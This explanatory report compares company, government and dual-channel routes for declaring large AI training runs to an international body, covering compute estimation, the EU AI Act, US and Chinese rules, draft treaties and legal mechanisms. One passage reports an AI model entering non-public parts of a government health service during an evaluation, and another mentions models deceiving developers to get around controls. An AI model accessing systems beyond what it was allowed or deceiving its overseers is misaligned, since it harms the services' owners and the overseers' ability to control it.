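# Who should report large AI training runs to an international body: the companies or their governments?

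## What is a training-run declaration, and who could make it?

A training-run declaration is a formal report to a public authority about a large computation that creates or changes an AI model. It lists who is running the computation, how large it will be, where the computers are, and when the work begins and ends. It is usually filed before the computation starts. Several proposals for international control of AI would have one international body collect these declarations in a registry. The proposals differ on who should file them. A company could report its own training runs, its government could report them, or both could.

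### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly. A training run is a computing process that sets or changes parameters in this way. Pre-training comes first and builds general ability from a large amount of data. Later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, adapt the result.

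Legal texts differ on what counts as a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, counts any process that optimises parameters, at any stage, as a training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and count all later work by the same company as part of the same model. A company that spends a year refining one model could therefore have to file several reports under the draft treaty but only one notification under the EU rules.

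The usual measure of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic on the computer. There are two common ways to count them. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives typical values for H, U and L. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second in the standard 16-bit number format, language-model training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak, and the largest runs last two to four months. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days at 40% utilisation would therefore need about 29,000 H100s.

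The second method works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in use, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The six comes from two passes over each token. The forward pass, which produces an output, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues got from a more detailed count.

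Adding up the operations in a training run is easier than deciding which ones to count. The European Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, whereas Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit equivalents when that gives a higher total. If each national authority applied its own counting rules, the figures in an international registry would not be comparable, so the registry needs one set of rules whether companies or governments file.

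### Why so few organisations run the largest ones

Few organisations can use tens of thousands of advanced chips on one job for months. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and in July 2024 xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000, according to Erben and colleagues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that "only a few companies", the frontier developers, can do frontier runs, and that each does one or two a year. That estimate fits large pre-training runs better than post-training, which companies can repeat far more often.

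How many organisations would have to file depends on the threshold above which a run must be reported. The same paper describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The AI Act uses 10^25. Scher and colleagues would require reports from 10^22 and ban new runs above 10^24. With the chip speed and running time assumed above, a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 2,900 H100s, and a 10^22 run takes about three. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to about 2,000. At 10^26, an agency could deal directly with a handful of companies. At 10^22, it would receive reports from universities and small firms in dozens of countries, which would make the case for national offices to collect them much stronger.

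### What a declaration might contain

At notification, the EU asks only for the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and an account of how the company reached the estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend adding enough detail for the regulator to repeat the calculation. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national databases of advanced models, gives another list of what to report. Scher and colleagues go furthest. They want all the training code and data, with supervised access for the international body's staff.

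| Item | What the filing would hold | Source of the requirement or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Basic information on the organisation | McKernon and colleagues |
| Purpose | Description of the model's functions | McKernon and colleagues |
| Planned size | FLOP estimate and method of estimation | European Commission |
| Sites and hardware | Number and type of chips in each cluster, and networking where a run spans several places | Erben and colleagues |
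| Dates | Shortest and longest planned duration, milestones, expected completion | Erben and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Security standards that protect the model, results of the developer's own tests | McKernon and colleagues |
| Code and data | Everything used in training, under supervised access | Scher and colleagues |

A rival would learn little from a FLOP estimate. But training code and data are among the most valuable things a frontier developer owns, so who reads a filing first matters much more if it includes them.

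### Advance notice, periodic reports and registration

An advance notification covers one planned run and arrives before the run starts. It is hard to pin down when a developer knows enough to file. According to Erben and colleagues, a company planning its infrastructure three to twelve months ahead has only a rough idea of the model's size, and small scaling experiments two to six weeks ahead firm up the estimate. They favour notice when the company commits its computers to the run, which their timeline places between a few days and two weeks before the start (their summary says three to four weeks). The AI Act's deadline also depends on what the company knows, since it must notify within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold.

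Under periodic reporting, a developer or a state would report every six or twelve months on all runs in that time. This suits companies that train more or less continuously and have no clear starting date to announce. Registration covers models rather than runs. McKernon and colleagues would have developers enter a model in a national registry before public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. A model kept for internal use would never appear in such a registry, even if the run that produced it was the largest of the year. A registry of training runs therefore needs advance notice, and a follow-up report can replace the estimate with the actual figure.

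### Three routes to an international body

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, and a state party is a state that has accepted a particular treaty. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules. It covers the state's territory and, to a lesser extent, its citizens and companies abroad. Two countries may have jurisdiction over an AI training run: the home state, where the developer has its headquarters or legal seat, and the host state, where the computers are. Most international agencies deal only with states, but a supranational body, such as the European Commission, can directly bind people and companies in its member states.

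Under direct filing, a developer that estimates a planned run will pass the threshold sends the declaration straight to the international body. A company officer signs it, and the company is responsible for any errors. The international body is the first outsider to see the data, and the developer's government gets a copy if the rules provide for one. The EU already uses direct filing within its borders. Companies notify the Commission themselves, and the Commission can fine those that don't. A new global agency could not fine companies unless states gave it that power.

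A state declaration goes through a national authority, the government office that collects companies' reports under the country's own law. The office checks the developer's figures, asks for corrections and prepares a declaration, which an official signs on behalf of the state. The state is then liable to the other parties for the declaration, and the company is liable to its own government for the information it supplied. The national authority sees everything first and can decide, within the treaty's rules, how much detail to pass on. Scher and colleagues take this approach. Their Article IV requires each party to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" before they begin. The extra step takes time, and the authority will have very little if a developer is sure of its plans only days before the run starts.

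The remaining route is dual-channel reporting, in which the developer and the state each report the same run and the international body compares the two reports. Each signs and answers for its own report, and the data reach the national authority and the international body at about the same time. The comparison is most useful if the state has its own information, for instance from data-centre operators. If the national authority copied the company's figure, any mistake in it would appear in both reports and the comparison would miss it. In some other hybrid models, companies supply technical data and states vouch for the list of companies. Others link national registries through an international check.

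### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that its contents are true, and completeness, meaning that it leaves out nothing reportable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for computing, between verifying that declared uses of AI chips are as claimed and verifying that there are no undeclared uses.

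To check that a declaration is correct, Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both the hardware count and the model-based count and comparing them. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company near a reporting threshold could understate its figure without raising suspicion. If the true figure were 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could adjust one estimate to 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold, and the gap between the two estimates would still look ordinary. Cloud companies, which rent out computers and record their use for billing, could supply an independent figure where the law allows it.

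Completeness is harder to check, because the evidence has to come from outside the declaration. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Smaller known companies hold some of the other 4.5 million, and some have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on 2,900 chips could fit in a building below that limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no reporting regime yet has an independent technical way to confirm either the reported figures or the absence of hidden runs.

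A company can vouch only for its own training runs, but a state can promise that its declaration covers every developer in its jurisdiction, and other states can hold it to that promise. If only companies file, nobody makes that promise, and the international body itself has to find any companies that haven't filed.

### How to compare the routes

The three routes differ on six criteria. The first is coverage, the share of reportable runs that reach the registry, including runs by a government's own agencies and runs that a company carries out on rented computers abroad. The second is the accuracy of the reported figures, which a developer knows best but also has the strongest motive to distort. The third is access, which concerns what happens after a doubtful report, above all whether the international body can question engineers, see records and enter a data centre. The fourth is secrecy,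 which depends on how many offices hold sensitive data and how much damage a leak from any of them would do.

Legal force is the power to compel a report and punish a false one, and it depends on who has authority over the sender. The last criterion is acceptability to governments, because states write the treaty and can refuse to join it. So a filing system that does well on the other five criteria is of little use if the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, will not let its companies take part.

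## Whom do AI developers report to now, and what do the proposals suggest?

No global body receives reports of AI training runs today. The closest thing to a training-run declaration is the notification that the EU's AI Act requires companies to send to the European Commission. Developers also answer a voluntary questionnaire from an international organisation and report safety incidents to American state governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to AI incidents. Unlike the EU's rules, most proposals for an international regime put a government between the company and the international body.

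### From companies to the European Commission

Article 51 of the AI Act defines which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at scale. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or effects are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require the full legislative process.

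Article 52 requires developers to report a model within two weeks of when it meets the condition or when they learn that it will. According to the law's preamble, notice can come this early because developers reserve computers well in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If a company approves a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, it must report by 15 March, even if the run lasts until July. If it had instead planned a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decided in June to extend it past the threshold, the two weeks would start in June.

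The developer may argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject those arguments. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so it can act on a model that no developer has reported. It must publish a list of the models it has classified as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Developers of those models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

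Under these rules a Californian company reports directly to the European Commission. Article 52 gives no role to the US government or the governments of EU member states. The Commission can require these reports because EU law binds companies that place models on the European market, but a developer that trains a very large model and keeps it out of Europe does not have to notify the Commission.

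Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company up to the same amount for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. It sent its first requests in August 2026. The power to request information partly makes up for how little the notification contains. If the estimate looks doubtful, the Commission can ask the company directly for the records, without going through another government.

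### A voluntary questionnaire at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, also hears from companies directly. Its reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The framework opened in February 2025. An organisation that takes part fills in a questionnaire in seven parts, covering how it:

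- identifies and evaluates risks;
- manages those risks and secures its systems;
- publishes information about its models;
- governs itself and handles incidents;
- marks AI-generated content;
- funds safety research;
- contributes to wider social goals.

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed answers from 20 organisations in the first round. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese technology companies and some much smaller organisations, but no Chinese developers.

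So some of the largest developers will report to an international organisation even without a treaty. But the questionnaire covers little that they would want to withhold. It is about policies and practices, and a company can answer all of it without giving the size, date or location of any training run. The OECD publishes the answers, which gives companies another reason to leave out anything sensitive, and it has no power over a company that doesn't reply. A registry, by contrast, would need confidential figures from every developer above the threshold, including those that would rather not take part.

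### From companies to national and state authorities

The United States had a federal reporting duty for large training runs for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on the runs they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. Federal law now has no general duty to announce a training run or to report an AI incident.

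Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires advance notice of a training run.

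The state offices will hold information that an international body might want, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. California's law allows but does not require its officials to pass incident reports to the federal government. If the federal government promised other countries a complete account of American AI incidents, it would need either the cooperation of state officials or a federal law.

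In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public generally has to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and complete a security assessment before launch. Because the filing concerns a service, a company need not report a model that it keeps in-house. The national registries that McKernon and colleagues propose have the same gap.

The Associated Press and Forbes reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and adds no reporting to an international body, though an auditor appointed under it might examine a company's records of its training runs.

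### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a state-to-state arrangement for AI incidents, but have said little about how it will work. They held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Presidents Xi and Trump then met in Washington. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

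Each government published its own summary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The summaries describe a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI channel is similarly meant to let one side warn the other before a technical failure is mistaken for an attack.

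In November Bessent said the channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what the two sides should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions in early October. Its commentary on what the November talks should cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed the points to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a side fails to report. People involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues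 in November.

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report that draws on Reuters. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither Trump's nor Bessent's account mentions a rule for reporting incidents, let alone training runs. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November,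 within their existing trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel lacks data from companies. In both countries the developer will often be the first to know that a model has misbehaved, and a government can pass on only what it has learned. In June 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes.

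If the service had been Chinese, US officials could have used a channel of this kind to tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. But OpenAI would have had to tell them about it first, and no general federal rule would have required it to. California's law might not have required a report either, because a break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside all of its categories of critical safety incident. Most of these involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

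Christopher LaRoche raised the same scenario in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He asked how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A registry could help somewhat, since a country that had already declared a run could point to the declaration when explaining where the model came from. The incident channel lacks this background information and is used only after something has gone wrong, whereas a country declares a training run before the model exists.

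### Who would file under a treaty that caps training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed filing rules of the proposals. It requires approval and monitoring for training runs between its two limits, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Article IV requires the state to report these middle-sized runs to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, whether the government or a private organisation is carrying them out. The state must provide the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP, and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline. Once training starts, the agency can request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities.

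Under the draft, a company would have to give its code, its FLOP estimate and a way for inspectors to see the data to its government, not directly to the Coalition Technical Body. Each country would decide how to collect these, so national law would set the company's reporting form, its deadline and its penalty for a false figure. The timing could be awkward because, according to Erben and colleagues, a developer firms up its FLOP estimate only in the last weeks before a run. A company that was sure of its figure only two weeks ahead would miss its planned start even if its government forwarded the report the same day, unless the agency approved it early.

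The "reports" in the draft are applications for permission, and most would concern fairly small runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit. The applications would come more often from universities and smaller companies than from frontier developers.

The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation used earlier, they could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24. The limit therefore makes it hard to hide a forbidden run in a small cluster, but does much less to expose an unreported run just above 10^22. For runs that small, the treaty relies more on honest reports and on each government's knowledge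 of who is training what.

Its drafters do not trust voluntary reports. They argue that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. They want governments to find the hardware through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. State declarations have a clear purpose under this arrangement, because if American intelligence found an undeclared cluster in China, Washington could take the matter up with the government that had promised to report it.

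*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, also proposes a ban on training above an agreed amount of computing. States would commit to the ban and negotiate later over an international agency to enforce it, so the proposal leaves open who would report training runs to that agency. A cap doesn't require a registry, but the agency would need some way to find runs that approached or passed the limit. The ban would be compatible with reports from companies or states, and with independent monitoring of chips.

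### Proposals that oversee national regulators

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency supervise countries' own regulation of AI companies. A company would first notify its government of a planned frontier training run. As models become more dangerous, the government could also ask for a risk assessment in which the company argues that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the run might need the government's approval. Companies would also report on their security, large data centres and safety test results.

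Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres so they could catch runs that companies failed to report. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. A national authority with such reports could check the companies' notices against independent evidence, so an international body would have more reason to trust the authority's declaration.

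Belfield's International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national regimes. It would start with model evaluations and cooperation between national AI safety institutes, then develop shared safeguards, check compliance with them and try out data-centre inspections. A related agreement would give governments a reason to cooperate, since a country without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Companies would notify their own governments of training runs, and the agency could assess each government's work by sampling its files, without receiving a copy of every notice.

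When Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, he could build on the US reporting duty. Four months later, President Trump revoked the order behind it. An agency that relied on national rules would then have lost its American information, unless a treaty obliged the United States to keep the duty in force. A change of government could also end direct filing under an international agreement, because a country can leave a treaty, but withdrawing is more visible than repealing a domestic rule.

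Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, go further in focusing inspection on countries. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects. Countries would back its standards by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those jurisdictions. One of their models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety and leaves them to supervise airlines.

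To be certified, a country would have to show what its rules are and whether its regulator enforces them. A list of every training run would be useful evidence but is not the basis of the scheme. This avoids routinely sending company secrets to an international office. But the certifier might learn of a dangerous run only after it had finished, for instance when reviewing a regulator's past work. A country with sound rules and a competent regulator could also keep its certificate even though one company had concealed a run.

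The registries that McKernon and colleagues propose are national too, but common standards would let officials in one country read and compare entries from another. No international body would have to receive the filings. Governments would still have to agree on who may see an entry, because a shared format does not grant access. They would also have to reconcile duplicates if one developer registered the same model in several countries.

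| Proposal | What the company submits | What the state submits | Role of the international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Material for its government's report; national law sets the procedure | Advance report with training code, FLOP estimate and access to data | Approves and monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and Wasil | Left open | Left open, beyond the commitment to a compute cap | Countries would negotiate an enforcement agency later |
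| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Notice of frontier runs, security information and test results, to its government | Its national regime, for monitoring; no need to forward every notice | Harmonises and monitors national regimes |
| Trager and colleagues | Whatever its national regulator requires | Evidence that its oversight meets international standards | Certifies jurisdictions |
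| McKernon and colleagues | Model registration, to a national registry | Entries that other registries can read, on terms that governments would have to agree | None required |

None of the five proposals has companies report directly to a global body, although the EU and the OECD both receive reports from companies. Four of the proposals depend on governments collecting the information domestically, while Miotti and Wasil's leaves this open. The United States no longer has a general federal requirement for companies to report training runs, and it would have to create one before it could submit a complete declaration to an international body.

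## Can a treaty oblige a private company to report?

A treaty can lead to a legal duty for a company to report its training runs, but the duty nearly always comes from a national law, a supranational rule or a contract the company has signed. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a company can't join.

International law does allow exceptions. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), accepted that states can use a treaty to give individuals rights and obligations that national courts enforce. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes individuals criminally liable, but the court can try only human beings, not companies. States could therefore write a treaty that says "each developer shall report". But an international agency would still need states to give it the power to punish a developer that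 didn't report. There are five ways around this problem.

### A treaty that requires national laws

Usually a treaty obliges each state to pass a law that requires companies to report. The national regulator punishes companies that don't report, and a state that passes no law breaks the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, both work this way. Under the Protocol, each state reports its yearly production, imports and exports of these chemicals to the secretariat. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires companies that make or trade the chemicals to report their quantities to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can seek civil penalties from those that don't.

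*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, describes how companies' requests reached the treaty's members. In May 2002 the EPA invited users of methyl bromide, a pesticide, to apply for exemptions from a coming ban. Its biologists and economists reviewed the applications and combined those they accepted into one American request, for about 10,000 tonnes across sixteen uses. The secretariat received it in February 2003, two international expert groups examined it, and in March 2004 the member states approved 8,942 tonnes.

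The process took 22 months. A notice of a training run would take less time because nobody would have to approve it, but a national authority that checked every figure as carefully would still struggle to forward a report before the run started.

### A treaty that courts apply directly

In some countries, courts can apply a treaty without a separate statute. American lawyers call such a treaty self-executing. The Warsaw Convention of 1929, for example, made airlines liable for injuries to passengers on international flights, and injured passengers could sue in a US court under the convention itself.

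An unreported training run usually leaves no victim who could sue the company, unlike an airline accident that injures a passenger. Unless the treaty gave somebody else the right to sue, the government would have to enforce the duty to report. The usual American view is that a treaty cannot create a crime without a statute, so Congress would have to pass one before the government could prosecute executives for false reports.

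The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) also limits which treaties qualify. The ICJ had found that 51 Mexican prisoners were entitled to a review of their convictions because the United States had failed to tell them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

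Under the ruling, a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty shows that it was meant to be self-executing and the Senate approved it on that basis. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. The Court read this as a promise that the government would act later, which Medellín could not enforce. It also held that the President could not turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress.

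The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places the reporting duty on states, so an American court would probably find that the treaty doesn't bind OpenAI or Google. Drafters could address developers by name and say that the article takes direct effect, but the Senate can attach a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. A President could still order companies to report if an existing statute allowed it, as Biden did in 2023 under the Defense Production Act.

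### A supranational rule

EU member states have transferred some of their law-making power to common institutions. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national statute, and a developer can challenge the European Commission's fines in the EU's courts. Euratom, the European nuclear community, relies on the same kind of law. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) applies to "any person or undertaking" that operates a nuclear installation.

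No global body has this power over companies. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but it works through governments. Resolution 1540 (2004), for example, required states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The EU's method would work worldwide only if the United States and China gave an agency authority to make rules for their companies, which seems very unlikely.

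### A contract with the agency

Seabed mining companies report directly to an international agency because they have signed contracts with it. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of minerals beneath the ocean beyond national jurisdiction. Under an exploration contract, a company receives exclusive rights to an area and in return sends the Authority a report every year. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the industry.

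Under Annex III of the convention, the Authority can fine a contractor that breaks its contract, and can suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. The contractor must first have a chance to challenge the decision in court.

Each company also needs a state to sponsor it. In its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that UNCLOS binds only states, while the contractors are subject to domestic law. Sponsorship connects the two because the sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor follows the rules, which the tribunal treats as a duty of due diligence. The state must do its utmost to secure compliance, but it doesn't breach the treaty every time the contractor breaks a rule.

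At a minimum, due diligence requires the state to have laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance, keep them in force for as long as the contract lasts, and review them as standards change. A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough, partly because other countries might never see it and could not hold the state to it. A state that has taken the required measures is not liable for damage that its contractor causes by breaking the rules.

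If an AI treaty used this standard, a government that had passed a reporting law, checked the filings and fined offenders would not be in breach if a developer hid a run, but one that relied on voluntary promises, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would be. A stricter treaty could hold the state responsible for every unreported run, but governments would then have more reason to stay out of it or to deny that a run took place.

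A recent dispute exposed a weakness of the contract route. The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, owns two contractors, NORI and TOML, which Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. TMC's American subsidiary applied for a permit from the United States, which has never joined UNCLOS. In March 2026 the responsible US agency, NOAA, found the application in substantial compliance with American law, as Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) reports.

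The Authority began an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their contracts. According to the law firm A&amp;O Shearman's briefing *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), TMC's American plans largely prompted it. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* describes how NORI and TOML then sued the Authority before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, alleging, among other things, that the inquiry had harmed their legitimate interests. These were the first contentious proceedings in the Chamber's history, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

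In July 2026 the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and to tell both companies enough about the inquiry for them to respond. The orders are temporary, and by TMC's own summary the judges found only that the rights were "plausible". TMC's press release nevertheless quotes its chief executive as saying that the Chamber had confirmed these protections as legal rights (TMC, 2026). The Authority extended NORI's exploration contract the same month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

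An AI agency that took reports under contract should expect similar lawsuits, and would need a court open to companies, since the ICJ hears only disputes between states. It would also have less to offer companies. A mining company needs somebody to grant it exclusive rights to a piece of seabed, and even so TMC looked for another source of those rights. But an AI developer can train a model without any international licence, so governments would have to give it a reason to sign.

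### A condition for market access or chips

Governments that control a market or a supply chain can provide that reason by shutting out companies that don't file. The United States has used this method on Chinese companies. Foreign accountants who audit companies listed on American exchanges must register with a US oversight board and file annual reports. For years the Chinese authorities kept the board from fully inspecting accounting firms in China. In 2020 Congress threatened to end trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. The board and Chinese regulators reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

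The threat worked, but the companies and their auditors needed Beijing's permission to comply. A Chinese AI developer that had to file abroad to buy chips might need the same permission. Threatening to cut off supply is also less effective against a developer that already has its chips, because the supplier can withhold only new chips, spare parts and services. If the United States alone controlled the supply, other countries might see the registry as an American export control. An international agreement on who may buy chips would reduce that impression.

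### A global registry that companies already use

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol created an international registry where private parties directly record financial claims on aircraft. The United States and China are parties to both agreements. The registry opened in 2006, and a company in Dublin runs it under the supervision of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

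Suppose a bank lends an airline $100 million against a jet and registers its claim on 1 March. If a second lender registers a claim on the same jet on 5 March and the airline defaults, the first bank gets paid first. If the first bank never registers, the second lender gets paid first, even if it knew about the earlier loan. National courts apply these priorities. Nobody fines a bank for failing to register, because the risk of losing priority is enough to make banks do it. The registry's operator must compensate users for losses caused by its own errors.

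A state may also choose an office as its "entry point" to the registry, as the United States did with the Federal Aviation Administration. For an American aircraft, a lender files a form with the agency, receives an authorisation code, and then makes its own entry in the Dublin registry. An AI registry could work the same way. A developer would tell its national authority about a run, receive a code, and then send the technical details straight to the international body. The government would know about every authorised filing without having to prepare it or see its contents.

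The main difference is that banks want other lenders to see their claims in the aircraft registry, which anyone can search, whereas AI developers would rather keep their plans secret. Developers would gain nothing from an entry unless governments attached a benefit to it. The Cape Town Convention is good evidence that companies can file with a global registry, but it gives little reason to think they would do so against their interests.

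### When the agency changes the threshold

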